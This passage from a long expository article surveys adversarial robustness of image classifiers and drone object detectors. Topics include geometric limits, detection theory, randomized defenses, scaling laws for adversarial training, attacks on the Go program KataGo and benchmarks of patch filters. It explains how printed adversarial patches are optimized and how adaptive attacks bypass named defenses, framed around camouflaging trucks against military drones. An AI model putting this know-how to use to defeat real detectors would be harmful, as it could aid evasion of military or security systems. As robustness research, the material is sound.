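They also tested whether higher-resolution pictures are easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the size of the picture. Higher resolution by itself therefore does not help the attacker. They then compared enlarged digits of 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and found the CIFAR-10 classifier far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They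 attribute the difference to the complexity of the images. If they are right, having to recognize many types of truck in mud, snow and forest makes a drone's detector more vulnerable than having a better camera does.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much of the vulnerability of real classifiers comes from geometry. They looked for the region where a classifier's errors would do the least harm, one that contains a given share of the images but has few others within the attacker's reach. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon$ = 0.031, the best region they found contained 14.2% of the images, and 29.2% were in it or within reach. The adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53% of images under attack. Geometry therefore accounts for at most about 29 of those 53 percentage points,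 and a better search for regions could lower that figure. On MNIST, 8.3% of images were in the best region or within reach, and the trained model misclassified 10.7% under attack, so it was already close to the estimated limit.

This leaves about 24 points on CIFAR-10 that a better model might recover. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that they found a region, not a classifier, and that a learning algorithm may be unable to produce a model whose errors all fall inside it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers one explanation for this gap. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so the training data include almost nothing from the space just beside them, and the network may draw its boundaries badly there. More data might correct this fault of training, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that covering the space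 with altered training images takes a great many of them. This fault cannot be the only cause of nearby errors, because Gilmer and colleagues still found errors when they restricted their attack to the spheres themselves.

Adding random noise connects the geometric argument more firmly to real photographs, because the noise can follow a bell curve even though the photographs don't. If a classifier errs on 1% of copies of a CIFAR-10 image with added noise of $\sigma$ = 0.1, at least half of all such copies lie within 0.23 units of an error, although the noise has typically moved them 5.5 units from the original. Ford and colleagues found that the distance from unaltered images to the nearest error was also about what it would be for a linear model with the same accuracy in noise. Errors in noise are hard to eliminate, and a network that Ford's group trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images classified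 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones.

Their result also gives anyone buying a model a simple test, which is to check whether the defense improves accuracy in random noise. Adding noise takes no skill and no knowledge of the defense. Several of the defenses that hid their gradients did not improve accuracy in noise at all, so if a supplier claims great robustness to attack but cannot show any improvement in noise, the defense is probably broken.

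Human vision is the usual evidence that much greater robustness is possible. People recognize a truck despite pixel changes that mislead a network, so some efficient process must be able to do this. The comparison somewhat favors people, who have never faced a white-box attack because nobody can compute gradients through their visual systems. Still, few researchers doubt that a more robust classifier could exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone likely does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

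These theorems also show only that errors exist nearby. An attacker still has to find them, and a truck crew has to produce them with paint. The proofs assume the attacker can change every pixel in any direction, but the crew controls only the pixels its truck occupies, so it can't use an error that requires a slightly greener sky.

### Why detecting attacks is not much easier

Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors of altered images, but that didn't rule out a better one. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a good enough detector can be converted into a robust classifier.

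A detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that resists changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ without ever raising an alarm. Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a truck by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier runs the detector on the altered image and, if there is no alarm, outputs the detector's label. If there is an alarm, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that image.

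The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The classifier may find a different picture first, but that picture is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one, so it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original. At that distance, the detector never accepts a picture and labels it wrongly, so the answer is always "truck".

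Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one, by reading 010 as the nearest valid message, 000. Such codes can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct, and the same factor of two relates the perturbation size a robust detector can handle to the size a robust classifier can handle. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$.

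This classifier is impossible to run in practice, because its search would have 2³⁰⁷² candidates even if each of 3,072 values could only move up or down by one fixed step. The proof therefore does not rule out a computationally efficient detector. It shows that such a detector would be a breakthrough in classification, unless unlimited computing time at the moment of classification makes robustness much easier. Tramèr doubts that it does, because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data, and his construction uses more time but no additional data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and still do far worse on new ones.

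He then used the proof to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One paper reported 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector, counting alarms on altered images as successes. The proof then implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes half as large, but the best known classifier reached 30% against changes of that size. Another paper allowed changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace a 3 with a 5, yet the paper's figures implied robust accuracy of at least 74%.

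However, passing this check is only weak evidence that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors whose claims looked modest enough to pass, but it caught no attacks in the 2020 retests.

Defenses with proven guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. One certified classifier guarantees 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and a separately developed certified detector guarantees 37% for changes of up to 8/255. An army should therefore be as skeptical of a supplier offering an inexpensive filter for altered images as of one offering a classifier that resists changes half as large.

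The argument does not extend to printed patches, because it relies on adding up distances. If one patch is added to a truck and then a second is added elsewhere on it, each step is a single patch but the combined change is not, so two small changes do not add up to one change of a known size. A patch detector that needs little computation may therefore be possible. The proof also does not limit what a second sensor can add, since it concerns detectors that see only the altered picture.

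An alarm that detects adversarial patterns is also more useful to the defender in some tasks than in others. If it draws an analyst's attention to a truck painted with such a pattern, the crew would have been better off without the paint. But if it makes a drone's guidance system reject the image of the truck, the drone has no target, which is what the crew wanted.

### Who moves second

The order of moves matters even in a very small game. An army has two detectors, A and B, and a truck crew has time to paint one pattern, which will fool only one of them.

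| | Drone carries A | Drone carries B |
|---|---|---|
| Crew paints pattern *a* | Crew escapes | Drone finds the truck |
| Crew paints pattern *b* | Drone finds the truck | Crew escapes |

When a crew paints its truck to hide it from an army's drone, the side that moves second always wins. The crew escapes if it knows which detector the drone carries, and the army finds the truck if it sees the paint before loading the drone's software.

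Suppose the army tosses a coin before each flight to choose between A and B, after the crew has painted. The crew escapes half the time, whichever pattern it chose. Uneven odds would help the crew. If 70% of drones carried A, it would paint *a* and escape 70% of the time. The crew also has a reason to choose at random, because if the army knew the crew always painted *a*, it would load B. When both sides choose with even odds, neither can do better by changing its own odds, which game theorists call a mixed Nash equilibrium.

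Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved for classifiers in general that if both sides may randomize, the average loss under best play is the same whichever side has to announce its odds first. In the small game, the crew's success rate with fixed choices is 100% if it moves second and 0% if it moves first, but with random choices it is 50% in both cases. The attacker gains an advantage only if it knows the result of the defender's draw as well as the odds.

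Treating both sides equally can still leave the defender badly off. Meunier and colleagues work through an example in which two classifiers each err on 25% of unaltered inputs and on all inputs under attack. Choosing between them by coin toss reduces the error rate under attack to 75%, which is the best the defender can do in this example.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a defender who never randomizes has no stable choice against attackers who incur even a small penalty for each alteration. Such an attacker changes only those inputs close enough to a decision boundary to cross it. The defender can respond by relabeling the region where the altered inputs land, but this creates a new boundary to attack, and the cycle never ends. Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any fixed classifier, some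 random mixture of classifiers does better against the strongest attack. They reported that their own mixture outperformed adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but they tested it only against their own attacks.

In practice, people can solve only small versions of these games. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) lists known attacks and defenses in a table like the one above and computes the best odds with linear programming. The answer holds only until somebody invents a new attack.

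### How transfer reduces the gain

Randomization helped the army because each pattern fooled only one detector. Suppose instead that a pattern made for one detector also fools any other with probability $t$. With $k$ detectors and an even draw, the crew's pattern matches the drone's detector one time in $k$ and has to rely on transfer the rest of the time. Its chance of escaping is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,t}{k}$$

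| Transfer rate $t$ | 2 detectors | 5 detectors | 10 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% | 28% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 90% | 84% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding detectors helps little unless transfer is low, and the crew's chance of success never falls below $t$. At a transfer rate of 80%, going from two detectors to ten lowers it by just eight percentage points. The table also favors the army by assuming that the crew designs its pattern for one detector. A crew that has copies of all of them can look for a single pattern that fools as many as possible. Pinot and colleagues proved that in their model an attack that works on every classifier is never the best attack on any one of them, so such a pattern has some drawback, perhaps in size or conspicuousness, which a crew that wants to survive may accept.

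This explains why the randomized defenses in the retests failed so badly. The random resizing defense from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) can turn each image into more than 12,000 versions, but they all feed the same network, so one alteration can work on nearly all of them. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* exploited this. In the formula, $k$ was above 12,000 and $t$ was close to 100%. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad and Karame, 2018) found that randomness helped against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the defense, but did not stop those with full knowledge. To benefit from a random draw, an army needs detectors that make different mistakes, perhaps because they have different designs, training data or sensors. Only measurement can show how often attacks transfer between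 such detectors.

A physical target also changes what counts as success. Someone attacking an online image filter can keep trying, and one success may be enough. If the defender picks one of two detectors at random each time, and an attack that fools one does not fool the other, three attempts succeed at least once with probability 7/8. A painted truck has to escape every drone it meets. Against three drones whose detectors are picked independently in the same way, it survives with probability 1/8. The usual claim that the attacker needs only one success is reversed here, because the army flying the drones needs to detect the truck only once.

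Moving second is therefore an advantage for the attacker when it can learn which model it faces and act on that knowledge before the defender changes the model. Researchers who retest a published defense are in this position, since they have the code and it will not change. A crew that captures a drone learns which model that drone carried, and after enough captures it knows every model in use and how often each one is used. But if the army assigns models at random, the crew still cannot tell which one the next drone will carry. If the army can photograph new patterns and retrain its detectors faster than crews can repaint, the army moves second. If one pattern fools every detector the army owns, the order makes no difference, because the crew does not need to know which detector it will face.

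## What adversarial training has gained and what it cost

In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated that a better model might recover about 24 of the percentage points of accuracy that the standard CIFAR-10 classifier lost to attacks. By 2024, researchers had recovered 28. They could exceed the estimate because it applied to a model that misclassifies about one unaltered image in eight, while the best newer models misclassify about one in sixteen. Most of the gain seems to come from training on attacked images with far more data and larger networks, and each further point is harder to achieve than the last.

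### Training on attacked images

The minimax formula by Mądry and colleagues, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[\max_{\delta \in S} L]$, doubles as a recipe for training. For each training image, the defender first plays the attacker and finds a harmful change $\delta^*$, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

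The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In practice, about ten steps of projected gradient descent approximate the maximum.

An attack with $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 on the four-pixel truck detector lowered its score for the truck image from 0.20 to −0.05. One step of adversarial training on that altered image, with a standard loss and a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights from (1, −2, 1.5, −0.5) to about (1.03, −1.98, 1.52, −0.48) and the constant from −0.2 to −0.15. The original image now scores 0.29, and the strongest attack with $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 lowers that to 0.04, so the detector still outputs "truck". An attack that changes each pixel by 0.06 still succeeds, lowering the score to −0.01.

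Each step of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. An ordinary step runs the network forward once and backward once, and the backward run takes about twice as much work, so the total equals three forward runs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the equivalent of 27 forward runs for an adversarial step. Ten attack steps take 20 of these, because each needs a forward run and a backward run, and the backward run takes only about as much work as the forward one when it computes gradients just for the pixels. One more run records the output on the unaltered image, and the weight update takes the other six because it uses both the altered image and the original.

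Replacing the ten attack steps with one saves most of this computation, but training can then collapse through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the single step but loses nearly all its resistance to attacks with many steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that collapsed half the time. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and a small network averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only method in the comparison that did better used many steps and several times as much computation.

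### From 46% to 75%

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when no pixel value could change by more than 8/255. Accuracy was 64% against attacks that relied on transfer. They also found that a network must be much larger to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

Progress since then is easiest to follow on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The 2020 and 2021 figures below come from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard in *Auto-ART* (2026). The last row shows the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the July 2026 leaderboard survey from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

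| Year | What the model added | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training | 46% | 87% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled photographs | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | A larger network | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | Synthetic images | 66.10% | 88.74% |
| 2024 | 500 million training samples, mostly synthetic | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| 2024 | A modified version of the same network design | 75.28% | 93.6% |

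The 2017 figure comes from an attack using projected gradient descent, and AutoAttack would probably lower it a little. The record reached 71.07% in 2023, between the 2021 and 2024 models in the table. According to Bunzel, the newest of the 98 leaderboard models for this limit dates from 2024, and the best one's accuracy on unaltered images is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

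The basic training method has changed less than the table suggests. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small network trained with ten-step attacks, about the same as in 2017. The 73.71% model trained on ten thousand times as many samples as the original CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 images. An army with a few thousand pictures of a new enemy vehicle could not do the same unless it could also generate convincing synthetic ones.

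Attacks on ImageNet models can change each pixel value by up to 4/255, half the limit, but the pictures are larger. The 30 models on the leaderboard, published between 2019 and 2024, average 46.69% robust accuracy. The best of them has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary model has had 91.0% accuracy on unaltered images since 2022.

AutoAttack missed weaknesses in the 2020 retests, but this is less of a concern for models trained only on attacked images, because their gradients aren't obscured. In the 2026 work on catastrophic overfitting, the full AutoAttack set did no more damage to the models than its two gradient attacks alone.

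### What the next few points would cost

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 was still unsolved simply because nobody had trained a large enough model on enough data. In more than 200 training runs, they varied the size of the network from 6 million to 316 million weights, the number of synthetic training images from 5 million to 100 million, and the quality of those images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from these quantities. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

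$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The loss here mixes performance on altered and unaltered images. A separate fit converts it to accuracy under attack, which is about $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. Training takes roughly $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, while the usual estimate for a language model is $6ND$. The factor is so large partly because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, and partly because of the attacks during training.

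If $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and the loss stops at 0.48, which gives an accuracy of 89.8%. Flaws in the best image generator in the study raise the last term to 0.56, which limits accuracy to 83.7% however large the network.

A defender with a fixed budget does best by increasing $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. With the compute $C$ split in the best way, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks very slowly:

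$$\text{points below the ceiling} \;\propto\; C^{-0.117}$$

Doubling the compute removes about 8% of that distance. The 73.71% model used about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, and for that amount the formula puts accuracy 10 points below the 83.7% ceiling, almost exactly where the model landed. (The law predicts accuracy under a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack, which typically makes a difference of about one point.) From there, with the same quality of data, the formula gives these prices:

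| Gain in robust accuracy | Compute, relative to the 73.71% model | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.5 times | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 2 points | 6.7 times | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| 3 points | 21 times | 3.0 × 10²² |
| 4 points | 77 times | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 5 points | 370 times | 5.2 × 10²³ |

Gaining three more points on images 32 pixels wide would therefore take about three quarters of the compute needed to train a 2023 language model with 6.7 billion weights. Ideal synthetic images would add about 4.6 points without any extra training compute. Matching that gain with the existing generator would take 180 times as much compute.

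Even with ideal data, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This extrapolates almost nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest run, so the exact number means little. The estimate also assumes that methods don't improve, but they already have. The 75.28% model gained 1.6 points with a modified version of the same network design, and according to the law, the same gain from compute alone would have taken about four times as much compute. The leaderboard has no newer entries, so it can't show whether such improvements will continue.

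The study's results on small models are more immediately useful. The previous record holder had 267 million weights, too many for the amount of data it trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same compute on more images, scored 71.59%, about one point better. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute. A drone has to run its detector on a small onboard processor, so an army could do the extra training once in the data center and fit a robust model into less hardware.

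### Altered images that also mislead people

The predicted ceiling could be a flaw in the fit, or some attacked images might no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people also classified the originals. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions.

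If people got all the remaining images right, they would average 90.46% over the whole test, close to the 89.8% ceiling. The study classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because too few of the four people could recognize the labeled object with any confidence. Some had become a blur. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, such as "dog" for an image labeled "horse".

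Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the invalid images explain much of the ceiling but not why the model scores lower than people. The human average is also imprecise because it comes from three colleagues looking at tiny pictures, and nobody had designed the changes to fool them specifically.

Attacks change as models become more robust. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that means nothing to a person, but fooling a robust one more often requires a visible resemblance, such as making an image of a horse look somewhat like a dog. A crew that made its truck look like a shed to both people and models would be using ordinary camouflage.

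### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training provides no proof of robustness. Randomized smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), provides one by running the network on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and outputting the most common answer.

Suppose that 99% of the noisy copies come out as "truck", and that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with the 1% of errors just behind it, as in the geometric argument about rare errors. That boundary is 2.33$\sigma$ from the center of the cloud. If the attacker moves the picture less than that, more than half of the copies remain on the "truck" side and the vote cannot change. For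 a share $p$ of correct copies, the guaranteed distance is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The same function used to show that most points lie close to an error also shows that the vote has no errors within some distance of a point. The proof holds for any network and any attack, including future attacks.

Randomized smoothing certifies only small distances. With $\sigma$ = 0.25, which is noise of a quarter of the full brightness range, and 99% of noisy copies receiving the same label, the certified radius $R$ is 0.58, measured as a straight-line distance over all pixel values together. On a CIFAR-10 picture, changing every value by 8/255 covers a distance of 1.74, and turning a single pixel from white to black covers 1.73, so the guarantee includes neither change. Reaching 1.74 with the same agreement would require a $\sigma$ of 0.75, and few pictures remain recognizable under that much noise.

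Running more copies helps only slightly. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, the defender can claim a distance of 0.62 with 99.9% confidence, and using 100,000 copies raises the distance to 0.95. Software for analyzing satellite images might have time to run 100,000 copies, but a drone in its last seconds of flight does not.

Other proofs cover the per-pixel limit directly, but the certified CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned earlier guaranteed only 39% accuracy at half the standard limit. Certified defenses against patches need a different kind of proof.

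### Rounds of attack and defense in Go

The image results come from testing a finished defense against a fixed set of attacks. In the board game Go, researchers have studied what happens when both attacker and defender keep training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because it looks favorable to the defender. The best programs play far better than any person, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

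Their target was KataGo, the strongest open-source program. An earlier team had trained an attacker that tricks KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it, and a person can easily avoid the trap by capturing the stones inside the ring first. KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. In the table, KataGo uses the same amount of search for each move. The last row shows a version that Tseng and colleagues trained for nine rounds, alternating between a new attacker and a repaired defender.

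| KataGo version | Training against attacks | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 9% | 75% |
| January 2024, Tseng and colleagues | 9 rounds | 26% | 59% |

More than a year of repairs did not greatly increase the computing needed to beat KataGo. In February 2024 its developer added positions from the newest attackers to its training. One of these attackers had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version but won only 3% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker, using 293 days of computing on one graphics processor, and it won 75% of its games against the May version. KataGo had used about 41,500 such days in total.

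These shares make the defender look worse than it was, because most of KataGo's compute went into learning to play Go. Within the nine rounds, training attackers to find weaknesses took 18 times as much compute as repairing them. Each repaired version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and the last version beat all the earlier attackers.

The defender has to use compute to find attacks as well as to train against them, since it can't train against an attack until somebody has found it. An outside attacker that saw only the final version of the hardened Go program needed 5% of the defender's compute to win 81% of games against it, but won only 4% when the program searched eight times as deeply. The hardened program had also become worse at Go, losing 66% of its games against the version it started from.

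Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained the first professional-level Go program based on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. An adapted ring attack beat the program in 78% of games, and the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5%.

### When both sides spend more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side gains when attacker and defender both spend more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, higher spending by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender once spending is high enough.

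A small example shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, and that probability rises with spending. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker has to find one that the defender missed. If both sides find each flaw with a probability of 10%, the attacker has at least one usable flaw 61% of the time. At 50% this rises to 94%. At 90% it falls back to 61%, and at 99% to 9%, because the defender has fixed almost everything the attacker can find.

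The defender benefits in this example because the supply of flaws is limited and every repair lasts. The contest under a fixed pixel limit looks somewhat similar. Attacks have become hard to improve, and the 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues suggest that an attacker who already uses a good gradient attack gains little from more computing time. Defenders can still improve accuracy by spending more money, as the rise from 46% to 75% reflects.

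Training a model for this robustness takes far more computation than attacking one picture, though. The 73.71% model was trained on 500 million samples at 27 forward runs each, or 13.5 billion runs. Attacking one picture with 40 gradient steps takes about 80 forward runs, and succeeds on about one in five of the pictures the model would otherwise get right. This comparison somewhat overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the model is trained once to protect every picture. And if an attack within the limit fails on a particular picture, the attacker can't fix that with more computation and has to make a larger change.

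In Go, attackers could find new attacks even after nine rounds of adversarial training. The last ones were still variants of the same ring, and people find these variants about equally easy to stop, but the repaired program did not generalize from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks may eventually work, and that more efficient ways of finding attacks would help the defender. If they are right, the two sides have not yet put in enough resources for the defender to gain. A truck crew could also test far fewer variants than a Go program that plays against its target continuously.

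### Outside the trained limit

The defender chooses the limit on the size of the changes to train against, and the attacker has no reason to stay within it. Training for a larger limit gives only partial protection. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that ten-step training kept 46.95% accuracy at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, apparently with a separate network trained for each limit. An attacker needs no more compute to make changes of 32/255 than of 8/255, and even a defender who trains for the larger changes does barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

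Robustness to one kind of change also carries over poorly to others. A limit on each pixel allows small changes everywhere, while a limit on total distance allows larger changes in a few places. *Auto-ART* tested ten models under several such limits and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points.

A crew that throws a net over a truck changes a few thousand neighboring pixels by as much as the camera can record and leaves the rest of the picture alone. No entry in the table covers such a change. The 2024 models might do worse against a net than their scores suggest because nobody trained them on one, or better because the crew can't compute gradients on the drone's model or place the net with pixel precision. Adversarial training works with any set $S$ of changes that the defender can simulate and search, not just small pixel changes, so an army could include nets and paint. It would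 first have to know which nets and paints to expect and produce realistic images of them at every distance from which the drone might see the truck.

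## Printed patches against object detectors

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to mislead a detector and printed or painted on or near an object. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch as much as it wants but can't change the rest of the image. A truck crew, for example, can cover part of its truck with any colors it likes, but it can't adjust every pixel in a drone's picture by a few brightness levels. Patches are very effective when inserted digitally into images. On real objects, the results range from reliable success to complete failure, depending largely on how much the attacker knows about the model and how long the object stays in the camera's view.

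### Computing a pattern for pictures that don't exist yet

The attacker has to print the patch before anyone takes the pictures it must spoil, so it optimizes the pattern over many sample images at once. In simplified form, the goal that Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give for this is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[s(A(x,\delta,t))\right] + \lambda V(\delta)$$

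$A$ pastes the patch $\delta$ into a sample image $x$ after a random change $t$ in size, angle or brightness, and $s$ is the detector's confidence that the object is present. The attacker computes how each color value in the patch affects that confidence, averages the effects over many images and changes, and adjusts the patch to lower the average confidence. The 3D-printed turtle was based on the same idea.

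The last term, $V$, measures how sharply neighboring colors in the patch differ, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Attackers include it because printing and filming destroy fine detail. A distant camera blends neighboring dots into one pixel, so fine speckle turns gray. Printers also can't reproduce every color a screen can show, and many attackers add a penalty for unprintable colors.

Too much smoothing also weakens the patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested patches designed to lie on the ground around a car. In digital images, patches with no smoothing reduced the detector's confidence by 33% on average, and moderate smoothing increased the reduction to 81%. With the strongest smoothing tested, the patch became almost a single color and the reduction fell to 47%.

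### Nine filters and 94,000 pictures

Earlier studies tested patch defenses on different patches, detectors and pictures, so their results were hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defenses on one benchmark with 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They computed 94 patches with full knowledge of the detectors and pasted each into 1,000 pictures from two public collections, making 94,000 images. Most of the patches are meant to hide people, and in those images every person has one pasted on.

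Two of the defenses come with proofs, and Zheng and colleagues tested them separately. The other nine look for the patch and erase it so the detector can work on the rest of the image. The table gives average precision (AP) for people, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector finds most of them and raises few false alarms. Times are approximate.

| Defense | What it looks for | Mean AP with patches | Worst AP with patches | AP without patches | Seconds per image |
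|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.74 | | 92.70 | |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on ordinary images can't reconstruct | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 |
| PAD | Areas that don't fit their surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 30 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a detector trained on them | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.5 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.8 |
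| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra object class | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 |
| SAC | Patches, outlined pixel by pixel | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense detail | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.4 |
| DIFFender | Patches, using an image generator that also repaints them | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 |

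Patches lowered the undefended detectors' AP by 62 points on average. NutNet recovers about three quarters of that loss but lowers AP on ordinary images by three points. Results varied widely among the 11 detectors. With patches and no defense, DDETR had an AP of only 4.56, while YOLOv7 had 65.14. Adding NutNet to YOLOv7 lowered its AP under attack slightly, to 63.66.

Some attackers make the patch look like an ordinary picture, such as a dog. Most of the defenses hardly improve AP against these patches, but the patches are also much weaker. In one comparison, they left AP at 71 to 73, while patches that look like colored noise left it between 34 and 44. With NutNet, AP rose to 80 to 81 for the dog pictures and 68 to 80 for the noise, so the attacker gained nothing overall by evading the filter.

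New patches were a bigger problem for defenses that had learned from examples. SAC scored 4.17 against a pattern designed for clothing, which is below its worst score in the table (the table evidently leaves out a few attacks). When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own larger collection, which did not include the clothing pattern, its score rose to 71.29. The same retraining raised Adyolo's score only from 18.29 to 22.36. In Go, training against one attack helped little against the next, but SAC's result suggests that a large and varied collection of attacks can sometimes do better, which favors an army that can afford to build one.

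### Attackers who know the filter

The scores in the table come from attacks that used knowledge of the detector but did not account for the defense. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, and conclude that these can substantially bypass existing defenses. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained relatively robust. Smoother patches got past LGS, which targets abrupt changes in the image. Zmask and Jedi detect properties that a patch seems to need to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

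PAD's success deserves some suspicion. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of computing gradients through PAD's large segmentation model, and they credit randomness for DIFFender's partial resistance. Neither kind of protection held up in the 2018 retests by Athalye and colleagues. The benchmark's attack on PAD used a simpler method, making the patch resemble its surroundings. For five other defenses, Zheng and colleagues reused adaptive attacks published by those defenses' designers, and such attacks have usually proved too weak. I expect a determined attacker to do considerably better than these attacks did.

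Even if PAD did hold up, its 30 seconds per picture would rule it out for a drone in its last seconds of flight.

### On paper, at nine meters

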